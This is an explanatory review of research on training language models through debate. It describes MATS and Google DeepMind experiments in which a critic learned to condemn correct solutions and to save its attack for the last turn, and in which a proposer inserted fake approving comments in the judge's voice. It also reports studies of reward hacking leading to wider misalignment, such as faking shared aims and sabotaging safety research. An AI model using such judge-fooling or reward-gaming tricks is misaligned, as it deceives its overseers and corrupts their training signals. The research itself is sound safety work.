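Even so, the arguments remained readable. The author read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought training had taught the debater to find better evidence. When asked whether the debaters had started writing in ways people could not follow, he said he had not seen this but that further training might produce it. The amount his debaters quoted stayed roughly constant, whereas it nearly doubled for Arnesen and colleagues' debaters.

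The printed arguments, from the strongest debater, are in ordinary English with real quotations. Their faults take some effort to notice because the reader has to check whether the quotations support the claims. In one, the debater argues that a character, Johnny, finds an old woman amusing, and uses the same line about him laughing as proof of his reaction to two different events. Software had marked the quotation as genuine both times, and the judge sided with this answer. In another, the debater argues that a president's safest way to have an affair is to get his wife's permission, but all the quotations are about how hard it is to keep an affair secret, and none mentions permission. The judge rejected that answer.

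### A critic that condemned correct solutions

In July 2026, researchers in MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, published a stronger demonstration. They used competition mathematics problems from the hardest two of five levels in a standard set. A proposer and a critic debated, and the judge decided whether the proposer's solution was valid. The judge saw the whole problem, so unlike a judge of QuALITY debates, it had all the information the debaters had.

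Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and weaker model, in one set of runs and Qwen3-30B itself in another. The researchers trained the debaters with reinforcement learning under two versions of the rules. In the two-turn version, the proposer gave its solution and the critic replied. The four-turn version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final response from the critic. It also had each model write private reasoning before its first public turn.

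They compared these with two ways of training a proposer alone. One rewarded it directly for reaching the known correct answer, which they expected to give the best possible result. The other was consultancy, which they expected to do worst because a weak judge would often reward wrong solutions and the proposer might learn to exploit the judge's biases.

Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, both kinds of debate did better than consultancy and worse than training on the correct answers, as expected. With Qwen as judge, all four methods reached similar accuracy. Qwen could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so even a lone proposer received mostly accurate rewards.

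In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with Qwen as judge, but more slowly and to a lesser degree.

The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution it saw, whether or not it had found an error. Its attacks, which they call spurious critiques, were harsh and repetitive. A typical complaint was that a solution "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof".

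In the four-turn version, the critic also learned to hide its attack until its last turn. It first agreed with the solution, writing that "the proposal appears correct", which gave the proposer no objection to answer. After the proposer had used its only rebuttal, the critic declared the solution incorrect, and the proposer had no turn left to respond.

Both habits are language drift, even though the sentences are grammatical and easy to read, because a complaint that fits every solution gives the judge no information about this one. Part of the complaint's effect may come from the word "proof". Problems like these usually call for a final answer, and a short solution can reach the right one without proving every step. A critic that judges it as a complete proof may be making a true remark that has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Such a remark is harder to refute than a false claim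 about the algebra, because the proposer cannot point to a mistake in it.

### How the answers improved while the verdicts got worse

A proposer could keep improving while the judge was rejecting its correct work, probably because training scored each attempt relative to others at the same problem. For every problem, the program ran eight debates and compared each proposer's reward with the average of the eight. Training could therefore reinforce a solution that earned more than the average, even if the judge didn't accept such solutions often.

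In an invented example, a problem has four correct and four wrong solutions, and a solution earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if the judge rejects it. Early in training, the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.55, so a correct solution scores 0.35 above average and a wrong one 0.35 below. Later, the critic has learned to call every solution wrong, and the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The average falls to 0.175, and a correct solution scores 0.125 above it. The reward still trains the proposer to favor correct solutions, but less strongly.

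Judge accuracy, by contrast, falls from 85% to 62.5% in this example. It falls to 43% if the proposer has meanwhile improved enough that 80% of its solutions are correct, because a judge that rejects nearly everything makes more mistakes when more solutions are correct. In the MATS runs, though, accuracy declined mostly because the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

The proposer keeps learning about correctness only while the judge favors correct solutions over wrong ones. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected both equally often, this learning would stop. The published runs did not reach that point.

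### Whether the rules or the judge were to blame

The MATS team blames two features of the rules. The critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution, so it gains nothing by admitting a solution is right. It also speaks last, so nobody can answer its final claims. The team saw the same behavior with both judges and expects it with other models and subjects under the same rules.

The division into proposer and critic can also consistently bias the judge toward rejection. In a symmetrical debate, both sides can use a phrase that sways the judge, so its effects cancel. But the proposer cannot use the phrases of condemnation that a critic learns, because they argue only for rejection. To restore the balance, the proposer would need equally effective phrases of reassurance, and would have to use them before the critic's last turn.

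The rules explain why the critic had an incentive to attack every solution, but not why the attacks worked. A judge that checked the mathematics and ignored unsupported complaints would have given the critic no reason to make them. The Qwen case is the more troubling of the two because Qwen began as a nearly perfect judge of these solutions and was as capable as the debaters. Training still produced arguments that led it to abandon some correct verdicts, though its greater ability slowed this down.

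It is less clear whether these habits work on only one judge or would persuade many. Debaters trained with Llama as the judge learned similar tricks to those trained with Qwen, which suggests that the two models share a weakness. But the researchers report no test in which a critic trained with one judge argued before the other, and no test with people. An emphatic and repeated complaint might sway many readers, or a person who could follow the mathematics might dismiss it at once.

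The team mentioned possible repairs, such as a penalty when the proposer shows that a critique is spurious, but did not know whether these would produce a sound set of rules or whether each would only lead to a subtler trick.

### How far the MATS results go

Each plotted curve comes from a single training run. Reinforcement learning results can vary by chance from run to run, so the ranking of the methods might change if the experiment were repeated, although the researchers say their other experiments were consistent with these. They also spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for consultancy. That weakens the finding that debate produced better solutions, but it doesn't explain the spurious critiques, which appeared in debate despite the extra effort.

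The debaters' instructions included a note to seek the truth, and the team did not test the debaters without it. The critic was evidently dishonest despite the note, but the note might have helped keep the solutions honest. If so, debate itself explains less of the rise in proposer accuracy.

Each text was limited to 768 tokens, or a few paragraphs. This left critics little room to develop stranger habits, so longer outputs might show more drift. The limit might also have made some of the critics' complaints fairer than they look, because a solution that short can give the right answer and still be incomplete. The judge chose among three verdicts, and the researchers were unsure whether these were well worded for the task. If the judge was grading for completeness, some of its rejections of correct answers would reflect unclear instructions as much as susceptibility to strong language.

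The missing comparison most relevant to this dispute is with a critic that does not learn. If a fixed critic helped the proposer as much as a trained one, an opponent would still be useful, but training it to win would add spurious critiques without any benefit. At the time, a related research group had unpublished results suggesting that a fixed critic might even do better in similar settings. The MATS researchers acknowledge that this counts against adversarial training, which had been much of the reason for studying debate.

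Such a run is also small. The team estimates a cost of about $250 for 100 steps of 512 debates each. Those roughly 50,000 debates were enough for the critic to learn two ways of misleading a judge. Companies train their leading models on far larger budgets.

In a side experiment, the researchers let the models learn from the results of earlier attempts placed in their prompts, without changing any weights. The debaters then reasoned openly about how to persuade the judge. The researchers thought this looked different from what reinforcement learning would produce. A model adjusted by training doesn't need to plan how to persuade the judge.

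### What supporters of debate concede

Supporters of debate do not claim that it works with a bad judge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, set out the conditions for success in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 document that Irving co-wrote. According to the document, debate would lead to the right rewards only in combination with good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough possible strategies. A judge that yields to emphatic language fails the first condition, because people contribute to debate training mostly by judging arguments, either directly or through a model trained to imitate them.

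Training that explores more widely is more likely to find the best honest arguments, which a debater might otherwise never try. If the judge is flawed, it is also more likely to find the judge's weaknesses. A short training run that finds neither may look safer than it is.

Whether people can meet such conditions is part of a wider disagreement. In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a much more pessimistic writer on AI risk, for 90 minutes at a conference on alignment theory. According to the record of the event by gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky opened by claiming that today's institutions, or any close to them, cannot align systems far more capable than people. Irving signaled strong disagreement. The claim is much broader than debate, but those institutions would also have to choose the right judge and notice when debaters had learned to exploit it.

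### Debating leagues as a precedent

Some former competitive debaters who now study AI debate see their old sport as a warning. In American policy debate, speeches have a fixed length, so many speakers read at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible. That is roughly twice the speed of conversation, and newcomers can hardly follow it. In other formats, debaters have learned to describe their arguments with terms that judges reward, such as "structural reasons", and often use them incorrectly.

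Nobody designed the debate leagues to produce language that outsiders find strange. Debaters tried things, judges rewarded some of them, and the next season's debaters copied the winners. In the most competitive formats, teams sometimes don't debate the announced topic at all. The language became strange even though every team had an opponent with a strong interest in exposing empty arguments, which is a reason to doubt that an opponent is enough to keep arguments readable.

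The comparison fails in several respects. First, judges in these leagues are often former debaters who have learned the same conventions. They can follow fast speech, and it may give them more information per minute than ordinary speech does. Such fast speech is closer to the private convention in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, where speaker and listener adapted to each other, than to a debater exploiting a judge that never changes. League judges can also change their minds, so a trick stops winning if it annoys enough of them.

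Human debaters also work under a time limit and can fit more in by talking faster, whereas a model has a token limit, so the nearest equivalent would be to write in clipped, compressed English. The MATS critic instead used its limited space to repeat its verdict, presumably because repetition swayed the judge more than further points would have.

Policy debate has also developed remedies over decades. New arguments are barred from the last speeches, so a team is not allowed to save its main attack until nobody can reply, and judges are supposed to ignore any that break the rule. The MATS runs had no such rule, and the critic learned to attack late.

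A more basic difference is that league topics are mostly policy questions with no answer key. A league can find out which style wins, but it cannot measure whether that style leads judges to the truth. Researchers can check every verdict when the debates are about mathematics problems or QuALITY stories, which is how the MATS team noticed that its judge was getting worse. They could not check verdicts in AI debates about questions nobody knows the answer to, which are the questions for which people most want debate.

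A large volume of information also persuades people who have never judged a debate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their topics, prepare and win cash bonuses of £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to how quickly the AI produced large amounts of information. Coached experts could match the AI when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

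These conversations show that a large amount of material can persuade people, not just models. A debater that learned to overwhelm its judge with detail might therefore keep that advantage when a person replaced the judge. Even accurate, relevant information could come faster than anyone can check it. The conversations do not show language drift, because they had no opponent and no training against the people being persuaded.

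## The view that only the answer needs to stay clear

Supporters and skeptics of debate both worry about the language of the debate. A third view is that the language of the answer matters much more. People who use the finished model ask a question and get an answer without a debate. Badly written critiques may therefore be acceptable if they help train a model to answer correctly and clearly.

### Keeping the answer and discarding the debate

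An answer is clear if the person who asked can follow and check it. For the whole debate to be clear, a reader must also be able to follow the objections, the replies and the reasons for the verdict. Training can produce clear answers without producing clear debates. Suppose a proposer solves an equation and shows every step, and the critic replies, "This solution is a TOTAL failure and must be rejected." A reader learns nothing from the critique but can still easily check the solution.

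Irving and colleagues raised the idea of discarding the debate after training in their original proposal, though they added that a finished model could still simulate debates to strengthen its answers. They also wanted people to be the source of the verdicts. Where a model trained to predict human verdicts replaced the human judge, they planned to show both the same debates and compare their verdicts, which only works if a person can follow the debates.

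Google DeepMind goes further in its August 2026 post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Its researchers keep only the proposer's first response and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They would consider the debate to be working correctly even if the critic lied, because they can trust a solution more if it has survived the strongest attack available. The proposer writes first, without knowing what the critic will say, so it has to produce a solution that convinces the judge despite almost any objection.

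The comparison with an attorney fits one-sided argument better than it fits lying, since attorneys may not knowingly make false statements to a court. The reasoning also depends on attacks working better against wrong solutions than right ones.

### How firmly its supporters hold it

In the MATS researchers' experiment, the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to condemn every solution. The researchers said one could argue that only the answer needs to stay clear, but they would prefer rules that reward every debater for honesty. They thought the critic's manipulation of the judge might be their most important observation. They chose proposer accuracy as their main measure partly because mathematics answers are easy to score. They would rather have measured truthfulness or honesty, but found these harder to define.

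*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses a similar measure without defending the view behind it. A proposer predicts a label for each example, and the two debaters exchange arguments about the prediction. The theory scores the process by the number of mistaken predictions, so arguments count only through their effect on that number. This is reasonable for a mathematical theory of learning, and it doesn't imply that readable arguments are unimportant.

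Google DeepMind's researchers come closest to adopting this view. They write that they "mostly do not care" what the critic does, as long as the proposer's first response is correct and well-behaved. Yet they also describe the critiques as perhaps the most pressing limitation of their work. The critic pointed out real mistakes, but it also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. The team had to limit the length of critiques to stop accuracy from collapsing, so even on this view the critic's language matters when it makes the answers worse. The team worries that the limit also keeps out useful criticism.

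It is also uncertain whether the answers stayed clear. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did not measure how easily people could follow the solutions, so it is much better evidence that the answers were correct than that they were clear. The researchers instructed the proposer to make its reasoning "exceptionally legible" because the judge might be less capable, but the judge only had to decide whether the final answer was right. The researchers also measured accuracy by the final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as a success. In the transcripts, the proposer's first responses avoided the tricks that a proposer trained without a critic had learned, but the proposer still relied on mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

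### People as rule designers and auditors

This view also changes what people do. In Google DeepMind's account, people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules when something goes wrong. They do not judge each output, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. The researchers expect current models to judge the training of the next generation, and debate to make those judgments more accurate.

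However, auditors need to be able to read the debate too. An auditor who wants to know why a correct solution lost will learn little if the critic only claims that it has a catastrophic flaw. The problem is worse with long answers. Irving and colleagues imagined a model writing a 100-page report and the debaters showing the judge only small parts of it. The debate might then be the only text short enough for an auditor to read in full.

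Defenders of the view can reply that an auditor doesn't need good critiques to notice bad ones, because capital letters and stock complaints are easy to spot. Auditors can also measure how often the judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with known answers, without reading any arguments.

This reply works well for crude habits but less well for plausible lies. When Google DeepMind weakened its judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. An auditor can catch an invented quotation by searching the solution for it, but an expert might need hours to check a false claim about a long proof or a large program. Comparing verdicts with known answers can show that the judge is failing, but the people revising the rules also need to know which arguments misled it.

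### When there is no answer key

The MATS team needed its answer key to see that the proposer was improving while the verdicts got worse. In tasks without one, such as open-ended research or judging the quality of writing, researchers may see only how often the judge accepts the proposer's work.

Suppose this acceptance rate falls from 60% to 40% during training. At the start, 62.5% of the answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table gives two invented explanations for the fall.

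| What happened | Correct answers | Judge accepts correct answers | Judge accepts wrong answers | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers got worse | 37.5% | 90% | 10% | 40% |
| Answers improved, but the critic learned to mislead the judge | 75% | 50% | 10% | 40% |

In the first case the researchers should stop training, and in the second they might want to continue. The acceptance rate is the same in both. Readable critiques would help the researchers tell the two cases apart, because a person could check whether the objections were sound.

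Google DeepMind suggests that researchers without an answer key could train smaller models with a smaller judge, then use a more powerful model that took no part in training to assess the answers. This could show whether a set of rules works on tasks without clear answers. But it can't be used on the most capable models, because no stronger model exists to check them. The stronger model may also share weaknesses with the training judge. The paper suggests that the errors a proposer can exploit in a model judge may be similar across many questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question.

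Another option is to mix in some questions with known answers and watch for falling accuracy on them. The MATS researchers mention such periodic checks. These checks would catch a critic that attacks everything, but they could miss one that misleads the judge only on questions of taste or value, where false arguments are harder to recognize.

One could also reply that a stable enough training method makes the problem less urgent. In Google DeepMind's main debate runs, accuracy leveled off instead of rising and then falling, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less. But the team could tell that accuracy had leveled off, and that its limits on critique length were working, because it had the correct answers. Someone training a model to do research wouldn't have them, and would have to assume that the same limits still worked.

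### One model playing both roles

The critic's language would matter less if the critic were a separate model that nobody used after training. In Google DeepMind's runs, the proposer and critic were the same model with different instructions. Roughly half of each training batch trained the model to write solutions and half trained it to write critiques, and both updated the same weights. A combative or deceptive style learned for critiques could therefore appear in answers. Some researchers with a background in competitive debating worry about this, and one has warned that training a model to be an aggressive debater could "leak bad propensities".

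Separate weights would reduce the risk but double the memory that training needs. A critic that does not learn would avoid the risk, but in Google DeepMind's preliminary experiments, training with such a critic worked no better than training without one.

There is some evidence so far that the style of the arguments does not spread to the answers. In runs with a weakened judge and an extra turn for the proposer, the proposer's rebuttals filled up with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Its opening solutions did not, even though the same model wrote both under the same name. But it wrote these solutions for the same kind of mathematics problem, with the same instructions, as in training. A user might ask the finished model to review an essay or check a colleague's code, which is much closer to the critic's job.

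Research on a method called inoculation prompting gives a more general reason to think that a style can stay in one role. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to short mathematics questions, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picked up both habits. But when every training example began with the instruction "You always capitalize your responses", the model wrote almost nothing in capitals once the instruction was removed, though it still answered in Spanish. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the capitals less surprising, so training changes the model's general way of writing less. Similarly, a model that learns to shout while instructed to play an aggressive critic might not shout at users.

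The debate experiments, however, used quite different instructions. Google DeepMind's default prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who confirmed correct solutions and never misled the judge. Training rewarded the critic for attacking anyway, and it learned to do so. Tan and colleagues found that their method depended on the instruction describing the unwanted behavior. In an experiment with insecure code, a similar instruction that did not mention the behavior failed to contain its effects. Their work suggests that telling a critic it may lie could protect the model's ordinary answers better than telling it to be honest.

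Google DeepMind used such a prompt in a stress test with the weakened judge, telling the critic it was free to lie and the proposer to give wrong answers. After training, the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as with the usual prompts, but the judge's verdicts were worse. The test measured accuracy and the judge's performance, so it does not show whether the prompt kept the critic's habits from carrying over to other tasks.

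Even a habit that seems to have disappeared can return in some contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and computer code with hidden security flaws. With 20% flawed code in the mixture, the model gave harmful or deceptive answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the researchers asked for the answers in a format resembling code, the rate was 22.3%. After inoculation prompting, instructions that merely resembled the one used in training could also bring the bad behavior back, even when they meant the opposite.

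A model trained for debate also learns from a mixture of solutions and critiques. If the same thing happens, it could pass tests on ordinary questions and still become dishonest when a user asks it to find fault with something. The effect might be weaker in debate because the model learns from its own outputs, and Dubiński and colleagues found less of the problem with that kind of training. Both Dubiński's group and Tan's used supervised training, in which a model imitates examples, and neither studied debate.

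### From tricking a judge to wider misbehavior

Something worse than a change of tone may carry over. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned reward hacking, or earning reward through flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to pretend to share their developers' aims, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on a narrow kind of bad behavior produces a much broader kind.

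Google DeepMind's main stated reason for studying debate is to prevent emergent misalignment. A critic that exposes cheating stops the proposer from earning rewards for it. But training also rewards the critic for misleading the judge, and the critic shares its weights with the proposer. If misleading a judge has the same effect as cheating on code, tolerating a dishonest critic could cause the misalignment that debate is meant to prevent.

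The finding does not show that it has this effect, because the models cheated on coding tasks, for instance by ending a program before the tests could run, and did not argue before a judge. That difference could matter, since a critic that exaggerates is at least doing something close to its assigned job. When Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an instruction that called cheating acceptable in this case prevented most of the wider misbehavior. Teaching the model the same idea beforehand, through about 56,000 invented documents, did not prevent it. The model spoke more favorably of reward hacking but became more misaligned after it learned to cheat. Describing the critic as an attorney may therefore help only if the description is in the critic's instructions during training.

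Learning to cheat does not always lead to wider misbehavior, either. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment with openly available models. Most of the models learned to cheat, but how much they misbehaved in other ways varied greatly. In one setup, a small model framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of tests of a single scenario, while in another, the largest model misbehaved hardly more than before.

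The closest parallel to the "Honest Broker" critic is a model that learns to cheat despite instructions not to, and results on such models conflict. Golechha and colleagues told some of their models not to cheat, and several of these later misbehaved in other ways too. Two other researchers in the MATS program trained large models on a more varied set of coding tasks, and for part of the training told them that cheating was profoundly unsafe. These models kept cheating but showed almost no other misbehavior.

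## Does an opponent still restrain drift under long reinforcement learning?

Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters on two rounds of stored speeches, and Anthropic's published run lasted 50 steps. An empty phrase that wins only slightly more often might not spread in so little training, so those experiments don't show whether an opponent would still restrain language drift in longer training. Google DeepMind's researchers suggest in their post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that strong optimization against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find and exploit the judge's flaws unless something prevents it. Their experiments tested whether a critic could prevent this exploitation.

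The critic largely kept the solutions free of tricks, but the critiques came to include tricks of their own. Training stayed stable only when the team limited the length of the critiques.

### The models, the problems and the reward

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model's verdicts supply the reward. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller public model that was never updated. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out math problems. The larger model started slightly below this score but soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was grading a model that was better at math than it was.

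The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. The team trained on half of them and kept the other half for evaluation. It used the correct answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run that rewarded the proposer for reaching them.

In condition A, the proposer wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In AB, a critic replied to the solution before the judge decided. In ABA, the proposer could then answer the critic. The proposer and critic each reasoned before writing, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning.

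The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each exchange. If six favored the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Averaging the verdicts makes the reward less noisy, but it also rewards a critic for an objection that changes one verdict in eight, even if the other seven are right.

To train a particular turn, the program generated the earlier turns once, sampled several versions of the chosen turn, and continued the debate from each version to a verdict. The critic could therefore learn which of several replies to the same solution lost the proposer the most votes.

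### Measuring the judge's errors

A rising acceptance rate could mean that the solutions are improving or that the judge is getting easier to fool. The team separated these with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

TP (true positives) is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN (false negatives) is the number it rejects. TN (true negatives) is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, and FP (false positives) is the number it accepts. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 means every verdict is wrong.

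Suppose the judge reads 100 solutions, 70 of them correct. Early in training it accepts 63 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones:

MCC = (63 × 21 − 9 × 7) / √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28) = 1,260 / 2,058 ≈ 0.61

The table compares this with two ways in which the verdicts could get worse. All the numbers are invented.

| | Correct solutions accepted (of 70) | Wrong solutions accepted (of 30) | All acceptances | Judge accuracy | MCC |
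|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 63 | 9 | 72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| The proposer has learned to fool the judge | 69 | 27 | 96 | 72% | 0.20 |
| The critic has learned to fool the judge | 35 | 3 | 38 | 62% | 0.38 |

In the second row, acceptances rise from 72 to 96, which raises the proposer's reward although no more solutions are correct. The judge's accuracy is 72%, only two points higher than if it accepted everything, and its MCC of 0.20 shows that it now barely distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. The MCC also falls in the third row, where the judge rejects too many solutions, as it did in the MATS runs.

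The team defines reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training, but this definition could include changes that aren't hacking. As a proposer improves, it stops making obvious mistakes, and its remaining wrong solutions may be harder for any judge to spot. The MCC could then fall without any change in how the proposer writes, so evidence of language drift has to come from the transcripts.

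### Accuracy with and without a critic

In condition A, the judge's acceptances kept rising while accuracy on the held-out problems rose and then fell. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) declined steadily. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy leveled off instead of falling.

Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. The run that rewarded correct answers directly reached 77.3%, which the team treats as roughly the best possible result. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of what the proposer lost by learning from a judge:

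(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This percentage is less certain than the gain of 2 points. The upper figure comes from a single run, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 75.9%. If that were the true value, the same gain would be about 65% of the gap. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one, and the four differed in their word limits or in the critic's prompt.

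The two conditions weren't perfectly matched. To keep training with two roles stable, the team cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a quarter. Only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. A proposer with a critic had therefore learned less at any given step, and this might have only delayed its tricks. The paper includes no solution-only run at the lower rate. Still, a delay alone would not obviously explain why accuracy peaked higher with a critic and then stayed near its peak.

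To check whether the two roles had stopped improving, the researchers ran debates between saved versions of the proposer and critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through the run, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After those points, neither role improved consistently, and they did not seem to cycle through strategies. The critic probably learned its most effective habits early, though its wording could have kept changing in ways that won no extra votes.

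### Solutions that wrote their own verdicts

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments into its solutions in the voice of the judge or the absent critic, declaring the solution correct. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, relied heavily on mathematical shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed.

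The paper includes one such solution, from the second half of training, to a problem about a secretary. During the day, a boss puts nine letters on a pile, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch.

The proposer reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible piles, and then assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 next. But if letters 2 and 5 remain, the secretary might type 9, 5, 2, as the proposer assumed, or 5, 9, 2 or 5, 2, 9 if letter 9 arrives later. If the secretary typed letter 9 before lunch, the only order left is 5, 2. LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *1988 AIME Solutions*, a set of worked answers from a teaching site, counts 576 orders that include letter 9 and 128 that do not, for a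 total of 704.

After reaching 128, the proposer kept writing. It produced a list of approving comments under the critic's name and concluded that "Bob can't find flaws". It then wrote an explanation for the judge, predicted an "easy win", and marked the requirement for legible reasoning as "done".

The judge accepted the answer. In the printed verdict, it repeated the argument step by step and called the reasoning sound. It also described letter 9 as the last letter typed, although the solution had put it first, without mentioning the discrepancy.

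Over the whole run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Its weights never changed, so the decline must have come from the solutions it was reading. When a solution already contains an evaluation, the judge may copy it instead of checking the mathematics. The judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language, but its evaluations still got worse.

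The form of the trick may also have depended on the prompt. The proposer's prompt included a warning that an opponent named Bob would scrutinize the solution, but in condition A no opponent ever replied, and the proposer invented a Bob who agreed with it.

This language drift is fairly easy to see. A person would find it odd for a solution to include its own favorable review, and would learn nothing about letters on a pile from reading it. The team used no second judge, so it is unknown whether the review would fool other models.

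### What changed when a critic could reply

When a critic replied to each solution, the solutions from late in training no longer impersonated anyone. One likely reason is that impersonation had become easy to contradict. If a solution claimed that Bob had found no flaws, Bob would say in the very next message that he had found one.

The critic's development was more mixed. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped or claims the proposer had not justified, and these objections convinced the judge. It also learned to complain about ambiguities in a problem's wording, such as whether the numbers were meant to be real or complex. These complaints seldom won most of the judge's eight verdicts, but they occasionally won one or two, which earned the critic some reward.

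The critic's instructions made little difference. Training produced the same nitpicking whether the critic was given the "Honest Broker" prompt or told to argue against the solution and, if it found no mistake, to direct the judge to the part most worth checking.

Two printed critiques show how a stock phrase can accompany both good and bad objections. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and assumed that a quantity could reach the edge of its range. The critic correctly replied that at this edge a key equation has only one real solution, not the three positive ones that the problem requires. The judge rejected the answer.

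In the other problem, the proposer found every value of x that makes three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic accused it of contradicting itself about the case where the first term is zero. The proposer had handled that case correctly, and the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

The phrase "the single, outcome-changing error" appears in both critiques. It comes from the critic's prompt, so reinforcement learning did not necessarily create it, but training did not remove it from false accusations. It has become a rhetorical tic in that it appears whether or not an error exists. The judge had to disregard it and assess the mathematics, and did so in these two cases.

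### Why unlimited critiques won

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The team attributes this to verbosity bias, the judge's tendency to favor longer text. Even a small bias would be enough to cause this, since reinforcement learning amplifies whatever wins slightly more often.

A longer critique can also help the critic by making room for more objections. Suppose each objection to a correct solution has a 5% chance of misleading the judge, independently of the others. A critique with 10 objections then has a 40% chance of misleading the judge at least once, and one with 30 has a 79% chance. The 5% figure is invented, but the example shows how a critic could mislead a fairly careful judge by raising many objections.

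Speaking second also lets the critic adapt its attack to the solution, and in AB the proposer can't reply. The MATS proposer had kept improving despite spurious attacks, but in these preliminary runs accuracy collapsed, probably because the critic won so often that correct and wrong solutions earned almost the same reward.

To stop this, the team told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The limits also applied to rebuttals, but not to solutions or private reasoning. Training went similarly at all three limits and reached about the same peak accuracy. The critic could no longer win through length alone, and the judge went back to checking solutions step by step.

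With a limit of 150 words, the critic still used bold type and emphatic language. It became more aggressive than at lower limits and occasionally dominated the game, though accuracy held steady. The team tested nothing between 150 words and no limit, so it is unclear how far the limit could rise before accuracy collapsed. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

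Short critiques are also less clear. In the critique about the smallest value, the critic stated that the equation had only one real solution but did not show why, so the judge needed many lines to work it out. A judge with less mathematical skill would have had to take the critic's word for it, and the false accusation about the geometric sequence sounded just as confident. A 100-word limit leaves enough space to claim that an error exists, but often too little to prove it to someone who can't check the claim.

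### A weaker judge

The researchers expected the judge to depend more on the debaters if it could not solve the problems itself. To test this, they turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words.

Without a critic, the proposer fooled the weakened judge sooner, using comments such as "The judge is convinced". A critic slowed the judge's decline, and a critic followed by a rebuttal slowed it further. Accuracy on held-out problems was also lowest without a critic and highest with both a critic and a rebuttal. The proposer trained with the weakened judge, a critic and a rebuttal was almost as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a critic alone.

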